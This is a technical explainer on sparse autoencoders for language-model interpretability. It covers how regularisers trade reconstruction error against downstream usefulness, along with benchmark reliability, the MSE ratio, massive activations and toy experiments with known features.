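# Reconstruction error and downstream usefulness when sparse autoencoders are regularised

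## Sparse autoencoders, reconstruction error and downstream tests

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to find out what those activations represent. At each layer, a language model holds a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers for every token of text. One coordinate of that vector seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the vector has coordinates, so each coordinate helps represent many of them. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list, and researchers hope that each direction stands for a single concept, such as French text or a word beginning with S.

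Nobody knows the true list, so SAEs can't be trained to match it directly. Instead, they are trained to rebuild the activation as accurately as possible from few directions. Because this is an imperfect substitute, researchers sometimes add a regulariser, which is a further term in the training objective that favours some other property. The resulting directions may work better for classifying text or controlling the model, but the reconstruction often gets worse. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how one measures the error and the benefit.

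### From activation to reconstruction

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ coordinates, and let the SAE have $m$ hidden units, called latents, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder turns $x$ into a vector $z$ of $m$ non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

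The $W$s are weight matrices and the $b$s are bias vectors, all learned in training. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero; in the simplest case it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent $j$ contributes to the reconstruction along one direction, column $d_j$ of the decoder matrix, so the reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$.

A toy case with $d = 3$ and $m = 4$ shows the arithmetic. Set all biases to zero and let the decoder columns be

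$$d_1 = (1,0,0),\quad d_2 = (0,1,0),\quad d_3 = (0,0,1),\quad d_4 = (-0.6,-0.8,0)$$

with the same four vectors as the rows of the encoder. For the activation $x = (2,\ 0.5,\ 1)$ the encoder computes four dot products: 2, 0.5, 1 and −1.6. The ReLU turns the last into zero. With the other three latents active, the reconstruction is exact. If the SAE may keep only its two largest latents, the sparse code is $z = (2, 0, 1, 0)$, the reconstruction is $(2, 0, 1)$, and the squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. With one latent, the reconstruction is $(2, 0, 0)$ and the squared error rises to 1.25. The fourth latent does nothing for this input, but it rebuilds the activation $(-3, -4, 0)$ perfectly on its own, with a value of 5.

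Real SAEs are far wider. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents in *SAEBench*, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

### Sparsity mechanisms and added regularisers

An SAE with more latents than input coordinates and no limit on their use could copy its input through a dense code and explain nothing. Every SAE therefore has some mechanism that keeps most latents at zero. The oldest for language models is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latent activations to the loss:

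$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but also shrinks the values of those that stay active. Top-k SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models at scale, don't use this penalty. They keep the $k$ largest latents for each input and zero the rest, as in the toy example, so the loss is just the reconstruction error.

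BatchTopK applies the same idea to a whole batch. For $B$ inputs, it keeps the $kB$ largest activations overall, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). At inference there may be no batch to rank, so implementations such as the one in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead use a fixed threshold estimated from training. Activations above the threshold are left unchanged, and the rest are set to zero. JumpReLU SAEs use the same kind of thresholding, but learn a separate threshold for each latent during training.

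Matryoshka SAEs nest several dictionaries inside one another, so that a subset such as the first few hundred latents must reconstruct the activation on its own. This pushes general concepts into the early latents and specific ones into the later ones. Matryoshka SAEs are a borderline case of regularisation, since the usual version selects its active latents by BatchTopK and the nesting is a change to the loss.

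A regulariser in the narrower sense is something on top of the sparsity mechanism. Most take the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\, R$$

where $R$ is small when the SAE has the desired property and $\lambda$, the penalty weight, sets how much that property counts against accuracy. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for instance, takes a Top-k SAE for images and adds penalties on the activations before the Top-k step; the Top-k step itself stays where it was. The natural comparison is then a baseline SAE with the same architecture, data and $k$ but with $\lambda = 0$. An ordinary L1 SAE offers no such comparison for its own L1 term, because without the term it would hardly be sparse at all.

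### Measures of error and sparsity

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ over a set of activations. Some code also divides by the number of coordinates, which would turn the 0.25 above into about 0.083, so raw values from different papers are rarely comparable. They also depend on how large the activations are, and that varies from layer to layer. (Dividing a regularised SAE's MSE by its baseline's, on the same data, removes both problems.)

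The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fixes the scale by using the data's own spread:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean. If the squared error averages 0.25 and the squared distance from the mean averages 5, the FVU is 0.05. Explained variance is one minus FVU, here 0.95. Better reconstruction means lower MSE and FVU and higher explained variance.

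L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Neither a higher nor a lower L0 is better in itself, because fewer active latents are easier for a person to read but leave out more of the activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that values of 50 to 150 were a reasonable compromise across their tests. MSE should always be reported with L0, since an SAE can nearly always reach a lower error by using more active latents. Even together, the two measures can mislead. The benchmark paper and Gao and colleagues both describe a degenerate case in which an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation and reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, without revealing any structure.

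A different kind of error test puts the reconstruction back into the language model. The experimenter replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at one layer, lets the rest of the model run, and records the change in cross-entropy, the model's average loss when it predicts the next token. A smaller increase is better. Many papers rescale the result as "loss recovered":

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

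where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero. Higher is better and 1 is perfect. The trouble is that zeroing a layer wrecks the model so thoroughly that almost anything looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, yet with its reconstructions in place GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

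### Tests of usefulness

*SAEBench* is a public suite of eight evaluations. Most tests researchers now use to argue for a regulariser come from it or resemble one of its evaluations.

Sparse probing tests whether a small number of latents is enough to detect a concept. For each labelled concept, it picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, fits a logistic regression on their activations, and reports accuracy on held-out text. The standard version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, including professions in short biographies, the language of a document and the topic of a news story. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and a more careful fitting procedure.

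Absorption is a failure that sparsity itself encourages. In the web post that first released the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the example of one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE saves an active latent if the "short" latent also writes the S direction and the general latent stays off. Anyone who relied on the general latent to find words beginning with S would then miss this one for no visible reason. To detect this, the benchmark trains an ordinary classifier on the activations for each first letter, takes its weight direction $p$, and asks which latents supply that direction when the letter is present:

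$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

The main latents are those that sparse probing selects for the letter. If they contribute 1 unit and other latents contribute 3, the score for that token is 0.75. Lower scores are better, but the benchmark's charts plot one minus the score, so higher is better there. Dead latents can make an SAE look better on this test than it is. ReLU SAEs seemed to have little absorption in the first release but had the most after the team improved their training, and the team attributed the earlier result to a high share of dead latents.

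Spurious correlation removal (SCR) asks whether two concepts that occur together have separate latents. The test trains a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so that the classifier picks up gender along with profession. It then sets to zero the $n$ latents most associated with gender and measures accuracy on a balanced set:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

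$A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the right labels. If the biased classifier scores 0.60, the oracle 0.95, and the classifier after ablation 0.74, SCR is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4. A higher SCR is better.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. It trains one probe per class, zeroes the latents most relevant to one class, and compares the damage: the average drop in accuracy for the matching probe, minus the average drop for the others. If removing the "accountant" latents costs the accountant probe 0.25 and the remaining probes 0.02, the contribution to TPP is 0.23. Higher is better. (The formula printed in *SAEBench* has the opposite sign, which contradicts its text.)

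Steering success has no agreed formula. The experimenter adds a multiple of a latent's decoder column to the model's activations, $x + \alpha d_j$, generates text, and scores how often the output shows the intended change. A higher score is better if the text stays coherent, but a large $\alpha$ tends to make it incoherent. The closest test in the benchmark is RAVEL, which copies latent values from one entity to another, for instance from Tokyo to Paris, so that the model might place Paris in Japan. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how well other facts are preserved, such as that Parisians speak French.

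All of these tests rank SAEs against one another, so a high rank doesn't show that an SAE is useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reviews work in which plain logistic regression on the activations did better than probes on SAE latents, and prompting steered the model better than SAEs did.

### How far to trust the scores

Chanin also ran each evaluation five times on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise at the 95% level.

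| Test | Score of the audited SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

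SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data, where the true features are known, SCR with 10 latents zeroed ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends no longer using either metric, and the evidence for a regulariser is weak if its benefit shows up only on SCR or TPP.

The thresholds in the table cover only noise in the evaluation, and training adds more. When Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants better than chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and one part of RAVEL. A regularised SAE and its baseline are often about as similar as those variants. It is therefore easier to measure how much a regulariser worsens reconstruction than how much it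 helps downstream, and a small gain on a downstream test from a single training run is weak evidence that the regulariser helps.

A test also needs headroom, a gap between the baseline's score and the best achievable score, to show any improvement. In the synthetic tests, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 when a probe for a single feature could use 16 latents, even though the SAEs differed a good deal in how well they had recovered the true features.

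### Usefulness as a third axis

Even with those cautions, the evidence goes against judging usefulness by reconstruction error. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed somewhat worse than Top-k and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0 but did better on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. They also led on SCR and TPP, though that now counts for less. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether the most active latent changes when a word such as "space" changes meaning and stays the same otherwise. Plain ReLU SAEs did best, followed by JumpReLU and then Top-k, although the two newer designs exist largely to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. The experiment used GPT-2 small, an old and small model, so the exact ranking may not hold for larger ones.

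Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) gave a general reason to expect this in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, years before anyone applied SAEs to large language models. They were writing about variational autoencoders, which are probabilistic relatives of SAEs. Researchers commonly describe variational autoencoders on two axes, rate (the amount of information the code carries about the input) and distortion (the reconstruction error). They argued that a position on these axes shows how much information the code holds but not which information or in what form, and they proposed usefulness as a third, independent axis.

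Their example compares two image models. One has a high rate and low distortion; its code stores where the objects are, and its decoder supplies what objects look like. The other has a lower rate and blurry reconstructions, but its code contains more information about which objects are present. The blurry model is better for classifying images, and the first is better for locating objects. Usefulness therefore depends on both the task and the model that will do it. If that model is a linear classifier, the information has to be in a form it can use. They concluded that nobody can guarantee a useful representation for a task that is not known in advance.

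The argument carries over to SAEs fairly directly, with L0 as a rough stand-in for rate and MSE for distortion. Its point about form matters most. Suppose two SAEs have the same L0 and MSE, and both preserve the difference between French and English text, but one does so in a single latent and the other spreads it over forty. A classifier given every latent may do equally well with either SAE, but only the first is usable for a one-latent probe or a person looking for a single direction to steer with.

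## Why a penalty raises reconstruction error, and how the cost is expressed as a ratio

A regulariser changes the optimisation problem, so training will rarely produce the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error. If training always found the exact optimum, the error could only stay level or rise as the penalty weight grew, although a small penalty would raise it very little. Real training does not reach the exact optimum, and the measured increase in error is sometimes zero or slightly negative.

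### Error and penalty at an exact optimum

Write $E$ for the MSE on the training data and $R$ for the regulariser, both as functions of the SAE's weights. Take two penalty weights with $0 \le \lambda_1 < \lambda_2$. Suppose one SAE exactly minimises $E + \lambda_1 R$ and has error $E_1$ and penalty $R_1$, while another exactly minimises $E + \lambda_2 R$ and has $E_2$ and $R_2$. Neither SAE can beat the other on the objective for which the other is optimal:

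$$E_1 + \lambda_1 R_1 \le E_2 + \lambda_1 R_2, \qquad E_2 + \lambda_2 R_2 \le E_1 + \lambda_2 R_1$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the errors and leaves

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(R_2 - R_1) \le 0$$

The first bracket is positive, so $R_2 \le R_1$, which means a larger penalty weight cannot increase the penalty. Substituting this into the first inequality gives $E_1 \le E_2 - \lambda_1(R_1 - R_2) \le E_2$, so a larger weight cannot reduce the error either. When $\lambda_1 = 0$, the first SAE is the unregularised baseline, so no regularised SAE can have a lower training error.

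Suppose only three SAEs were possible, with errors of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.20 and penalties of 10, 4 and 1. Training minimises the total of the error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the first SAE has the lowest total. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the totals are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.21, so the second is lowest, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ the third is. Each time a larger $\lambda$ changes which SAE is chosen, the error rises and the penalty falls.

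The proof doesn't assume that $E$ or $R$ is smooth or convex, so it also covers Top-k SAEs. It does assume exact minimisers, and the same architecture and data with and without the penalty. The error can stay the same, which happens when several SAEs tie for the lowest error and one of them has a smaller penalty.

### Why a small penalty is cheap

How fast the error rises depends on its shape near the baseline. At the baseline's weights $\theta_0$ the error is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

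$$E(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx E(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad R(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx R(\theta_0) + g^\top \delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the MSE, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the error curves in each direction, and $g$ is the gradient of $R$. Nothing in the baseline's training pushes $R$ to its own minimum, so $g$ is usually not zero. Minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta + \lambda g^\top\delta$ gives $\delta = -\lambda H^{-1} g$, and substituting that back gives

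$$\Delta R \approx -\lambda\, g^\top H^{-1} g, \qquad \Delta E \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\, g^\top H^{-1} g$$

When the penalty is small, the reduction in $R$ is proportional to $\lambda$ and the added reconstruction error is proportional to $\lambda^2$. Cutting $\lambda$ to a tenth therefore keeps a tenth of the reduction in $R$ but only a hundredth of the added error.

The factor $H^{-1}$ determines which weights change most. Suppose an SAE has only two weights, the error has curvature 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and $R$ has slope 1 in both. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the first weight moves by 0.001 and the second by 0.1. $R$ falls by 0.101 and the error rises by about 0.0005. Nearly all of both changes comes from the second weight, to which the error is less sensitive.

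This argument concerns $R$, which does not measure usefulness. Halving every latent's value and doubling every decoder column halves the L1 penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but does not improve the latents. SAE code usually prevents this by fixing the decoder columns at unit length. Other regularisers can shrink without any benefit in less obvious ways, so a downstream test has to accompany them.

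### Shrinkage under an L1 penalty

For an L1 penalty the cost has an exact formula. Suppose the active latents have orthogonal decoder columns of unit length, so that each can be treated separately, and let $a$ be the value that would reconstruct the activation best along one column. The latent's value $z \ge 0$ then minimises

$$(z - a)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

Setting the derivative $2(z-a) + \lambda$ to zero gives $z = a - \lambda/2$ when $a$ is above $\lambda/2$; otherwise the best value is zero. Every active latent is therefore $\lambda/2$ too small and adds $\lambda^2/4$ to the squared error. The general formula gives the same result. The curvature is 2 and the slope of the penalty is 1, so $g^\top H^{-1}g = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the added error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \lambda^2/4$.

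In the toy SAE of the previous section, the activation $(2,\ 0.5,\ 1)$ had an exact code with values 2, 0.5 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, these values become 1.8, 0.3 and 0.8, and the squared error is 0.12. With $\lambda = 1$, the smallest latent switches off, the others drop to 1.5 and 0.5, and the error rises to 0.75. Dropping the smallest latent is sensible, but the penalty also makes the two remaining values less accurate.

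Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect on a toy network that compresses 32 sparse features into 8 numbers. The L1 SAE had 128 latents, with about four active at a time. Bal kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and re-optimised only the latents' values on 5,000 held-out activations. This closed 91% of the SAE's reconstruction gap and raised the values by 22.5% on average.

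Shrinkage accounts for only part of the 91%, because the same refit reduced the error of a Top-k SAE, which had no L1 penalty, by 65%. An encoder has to produce all its values in one pass, so an optimiser that works on each input separately will usually find better ones. The refit consistently raised the L1 SAE's values, as the formula predicts, but changed the Top-k values by only −0.05% on average.

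Bal also compared the two types at different sparsities. An L1 SAE with 10.7 active latents had an error of 0.00334, while a Top-k SAE with only 9.0 had 0.00060. The L1 SAE was therefore more than five times worse despite using more latents. (These are averages over three seeds on one small synthetic problem, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models.)

Shrinkage is also hard on information that an activation spreads thinly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analysed an activation with two parts. One is a fixed cue along a single direction, such as the trace of the word "wait" in reasoning text. The other is a random component of typical length $b$ spread evenly over $n$ orthogonal directions. Even if the dictionary contains all these directions, the expected squared length that survives from the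 spread-out part is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

When $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the component keeps at most 48% of its squared length if it is spread over 100 directions, and at most 0.3% if it is spread over 900. A cue of length 1 in a single direction keeps 81% of its squared length. The analysis assumes ideal decoding with a perfect dictionary, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of SAE training. They derive an analogous result for Top-k.

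### The MSE ratio

Whichever measure of error a paper reports, a reader can calculate the MSE ratio from it:

$$r = \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{reg}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{base}}} = \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{reg}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{base}}} = \frac{1 - EV_{\text{reg}}}{1 - EV_{\text{base}}}$$

$EV$ is explained variance. The three forms are equal because both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so the variance in the denominator of the FVU cancels. A fall in explained variance from 0.95 to 0.94 gives $r = 0.06/0.05 = 1.2$, or 20% more error.

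The conversion is sensitive to rounding when reconstruction is good. If a paper reports explained variances of 0.99 and 0.98, the unrounded FVUs could be from 0.005 to 0.015 and from 0.015 to 0.025, respectively. The ratio looks like 2 but could be anything from 1 to 5.

A ratio also leaves out the size of the error it multiplies. The variance lost to the regulariser is $(r - 1)$ times the baseline's FVU, so the same ratio can describe a trivial loss or a serious one:

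| Baseline FVU | Regularised FVU | MSE ratio | Extra variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 3 percentage points |

The top row has the worst ratio but loses a third as much variance as the bottom row. The baseline also limits how large the ratio can get. An SAE that learned nothing and always output the mean would have an FVU of 1, which is a ratio of 100 against a baseline of 0.01 but only 3.3 against a baseline of 0.30. Readers therefore need the baseline's FVU to judge a ratio.

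The ratio also does not measure the effect on the language model. Gao and colleagues found that downstream loss followed MSE closely when they varied only the width of an SAE at fixed sparsity. But at the same MSE, Top-k SAEs disturbed the language model less than SAEs with other activation functions. A regulariser could also raise or lower the downstream loss at a given MSE.

### Measured ratios below 1

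The proof says that $r$ is at least 1, and some measured ratios are lower. A clear example comes from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, who added an L1 penalty to Top-k SAEs with $k = 64$. They wanted SAEs trained from different random seeds to agree on the most important latents. They took the 50 latents whose removal most increased the language model's loss, and counted how many had a close match in an SAE from another seed. Their widest sweep used Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters:

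| λ | L0 | FVU | MSE ratio | Matched among top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 0.009167 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 64.0 | 0.009150 | 0.998 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 62.9 | 0.009137 | 0.997 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 62.6 | 0.009191 | 1.003 | 94% |
| 1 | 62.3 | 0.009448 | 1.031 | 98% |
| 3 | 49.7 | 0.011084 | 1.209 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 0.022775 | 2.484 | 98% |

From $\lambda = 0.3$ upward, the table roughly matches the theory, and the L1 formula predicts the size of the increase in error fairly well. These SAEs leave a squared error of roughly 380 per token. At $\lambda = 1$, about 62 active latents should each add 0.25 to that, a 4% increase, and the measured increase is 3%. At $\lambda = 3$ the formula predicts 30% but the measured increase is 21%, probably because real decoder columns overlap and the formula assumes that they don't. Nearly all the gain in agreement arrives by $\lambda = 0.1$, before any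 increase in error is visible.

The ratios just below 1 don't look like noise. On GPT-2, with five seeds per setting, the penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$ lowered the error (FVU) outside the activations' most dominant direction from 0.1394 to 0.1387. That drop is about twice the standard deviation between seeds and more than four times the standard error of the difference. The penalty that evens out responses to small text changes, discussed later, has also produced ratios on both sides of 1.

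One reason is that SAE training is non-convex, so gradient descent finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one. A penalty changes the course of training and can lead to a solution with slightly lower plain MSE. The evaluation data can also matter, because the proof covers only the training data. Delisle and Tan drew about 82 million samples from a pool of 5 million activations, so training used each activation about 16 times, and a penalty might reduce overfitting. That could explain the GPT-2 result, which comes from test text, but it can't easily explain the Pythia result, which they measured on activations from the training pool.

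The ratio can also be near 1 because of flat directions, which are changes to the weights that leave the error exactly as it was. When they exist, $H$ has no inverse and the second-order formula no longer applies, but the penalty can move the weights in a flat direction without raising the error. Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 in some direction. One latent pointing that way can represent it with a value of 10. Two latents pointing 60 degrees to either side can also represent it, each with a value of 10, because their sideways parts cancel. Both solutions are exact, so training a Top-k SAE doesn't favour either. The L1 penalty favours the first, because its values total 10 and those of the second total 20.

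Delisle and Tan proposed that this is why important latents differ between seeds. Their results are stronger evidence that matching can improve without hurting reconstruction than that this mechanism is correct. With $\lambda = 0.3$ on GPT-2, matching among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95% at a ratio of 0.998. But latents partly aligned with the dominant direction increased from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE rather than disappearing. They still made up 73% of the top 50, though they were now reproducible across seeds.

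With top-k selection, a tiny change in the encoder can swap one latent in the top $k$ for another, which makes the reconstruction for that input jump. Averaging over many inputs hides most of these jumps, but the gradients used in training do not include them, so training does not follow the true slope of the error. Bal found a Top-k SAE in which one latent was so close to the cut-off that rounding differences between the Windows and Linux builds of the same software changed the evaluation's results.

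### Unequal sparsity, dead latents and seed noise

A ratio isolates the regulariser only if nothing else differs between the two SAEs. Sparsity is the most common thing to differ, because many penalties lower L0 as a side effect. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs with no penalty at several settings, which shows how much the ratio moves for other reasons:

| Change from the standard SAE ($k = 64$, 3,072 latents) | MSE ratio |
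|---|---|
| $k = 32$ | 1.23 |
| $k = 128$ | 0.76 |
| Half as many latents | 1.18 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.88 |

A regulariser that halved L0 and did nothing else would therefore raise reconstruction error by about 23%. In the Pythia table, part of the error ratio of 1.21 at $\lambda = 3$ comes from the fall in L0 from 64 to 50. A baseline trained at $k = 50$ would be a fairer comparison and would give a lower ratio. For a regulariser that raises L0, using a baseline with the same L0 would give a higher ratio.

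Matching L0 does not make reconstruction errors comparable if the regulariser kills latents. An SAE with many dead latents is in effect a narrower SAE, and Gao and colleagues warn against comparing errors across widths because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. In one of the GPT-2 experiments, Delisle and Tan initialised one latent along the activations' dominant direction and changed nothing else. L0 stayed at 64, but the median number of live latents fell from 2,864 to 2,106 and the error ratio was 1.11. Any such comparison should therefore report the number of live latents alongside L0.

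Variation between seeds limits how small a difference a ratio can detect. If the error of one SAE varies by $s$ per cent from seed to seed, the ratio of two single runs varies by about $\sqrt{2}\,s$ per cent. For the GPT-2 SAEs above, $s$ is about 0.24, so a single-run ratio is precise to a fraction of a per cent. For SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the error outside the dominant direction varied by 2.6% across three seeds, so a single-run ratio of 1.03 on that model could easily be due to chance.

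### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have activation vectors at least ten times as long as the rest. These massive activations arise in the early layers, often at the first token of a text. The tokens serve as attention sinks, which are positions that take up attention when no other token is relevant. Because MSE squares the error, these tokens can dominate the MSE. Their activations also all point in nearly the same direction. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along this direction, the first principal component (PC1).

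If $w_1$ is the share of variance along PC1, the FVU splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The content FVU is the share of the variance outside PC1 that the SAE fails to explain. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so PC1 adds almost nothing to the total FVU, and the content FVU is larger than the total by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. That factor is 32 for GPT-2 and about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside PC1.

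The factor mostly cancels from the MSE ratio. As long as both SAEs get PC1 right, it multiplies the regularised and baseline errors alike, so the ratio of total errors nearly equals the ratio of content errors. In the Pythia sweep at $\lambda = 3$, the ratio is 1.21 for total error and 1.20 for content error. The factor does not cancel from absolute losses. If a regulariser doubled the error on Qwen, total FVU would rise from 0.0004 to 0.0007, which looks negligible, while content FVU would rise from 33% to 66%. For a model like this, the percentage-point change in content FVU is the one that matters.

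The ratio is misleading when the two SAEs differ in how well they reconstruct PC1. Delisle and Tan whitened the Qwen activations before training, rescaling them so that the variance was closer to equal in every direction. Measured on the original activations, the whitened SAE's total error was 2.4 times the standard SAE's, but its content error was 39% lower. About three quarters of its error lay along PC1. With the reconstructions in place, the language model's loss was 2.465 for the whitened SAE and 2.505 for the standard one, so the whitened SAE disturbed the model less despite its MSE ratio of 2.4.

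On GPT-2, an SAE trained without the longest tokens had about 810 times the standard SAE's error when tested on all tokens, but 0.98 times its error when the test excluded tokens more than ten times the median length. The large error also affects the model, since putting this SAE's reconstructions back at every position raised the model's loss from 4.11 to 5.32. An SAE trained this way therefore needs to skip the long tokens when it runs inside the model.

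The length of the test passages also affects total FVU, because shorter passages contain a larger share of first tokens. For one published SAE on Pythia-160M, total FVU rose fivefold, from 0.024 on passages of 128 tokens to 0.119 on passages of 2,049, while content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. A ratio that takes its baseline from another paper can therefore be wrong by far more than any regulariser's effect.

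Gao and colleagues centre each activation and scale it to unit length before both training and measuring error, so a massive token counts no more than any other. For their GPT-2 SAE, the content FVU was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations but only 1.03 times on the rescaled ones. Dropping the first token works for only some models. It cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

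Scaling the activations also changes how strong the penalty is relative to reconstruction. Doubling all activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles an L1 penalty, so the same $\lambda$ becomes half as strong. Averaging the squared error over coordinates instead of summing it makes the penalty $d$ times stronger. Both choices change which SAE a given $\lambda$ produces, but not how the ratio is calculated.

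That may explain an odd result in the same paper. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, the SAE collapsed at $\lambda = 0.3$, averaging one active latent per twenty tokens, although the same value had not raised reconstruction error in the earlier sweep. Delisle and Tan don't explain the collapse. If the second experiment averaged the error over GPT-2's 768 coordinates, shrinkage would have been about 115 per latent instead of 0.15. Ordinary activations have a length of only about 64 outside PC1, so nearly every latent would have switched off except on the massive tokens. The collapsed SAE still explained 95% of the total variance, but its content FVU was 1.00.

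Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Content error fell on all nine models in their main comparison, by 34% on Qwen and by 1% to 5% on the rest. But the average accuracy of probes on 20 latents, measured over four text-classification tasks, changed by less than one percentage point on every model tested, including Qwen.

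## Toy data with known features, where lower error comes with worse features

Synthetic data lets researchers check an SAE's latents against the true features, which nobody can do with a language model's concepts. The experimenter picks the features, adds them together to make activation vectors, trains an SAE on the vectors alone, and then compares its latents with the known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Sparse but Wrong* and found that when L0 is too low, an SAE with the wrong features can have a much lower reconstruction error than one with exactly the right features.

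### An SAE with the right features built in

Their main dataset has 50 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space and all at right angles to one another. For every synthetic activation, a random process decides which features are present. The stated probabilities fall steadily from 34.5% for the first feature to 5% for the last, and a random correlation matrix makes some pairs occur together more often than chance and others less often. Each feature that is present has a strength of about 1, and the activation is the sum

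$$x = \sum_i m_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $m_i$ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. On average 11 features are present at once, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this number the true L0. (The stated probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the sampling presumably turns features on slightly more often than they imply.)

They could also build an SAE by hand because they knew the features. This ground-truth SAE has 50 latents, the true features as its encoder and decoder directions, and zero biases. They compared it with BatchTopK SAEs of the same width, trained on 15 million samples at various values of L0.

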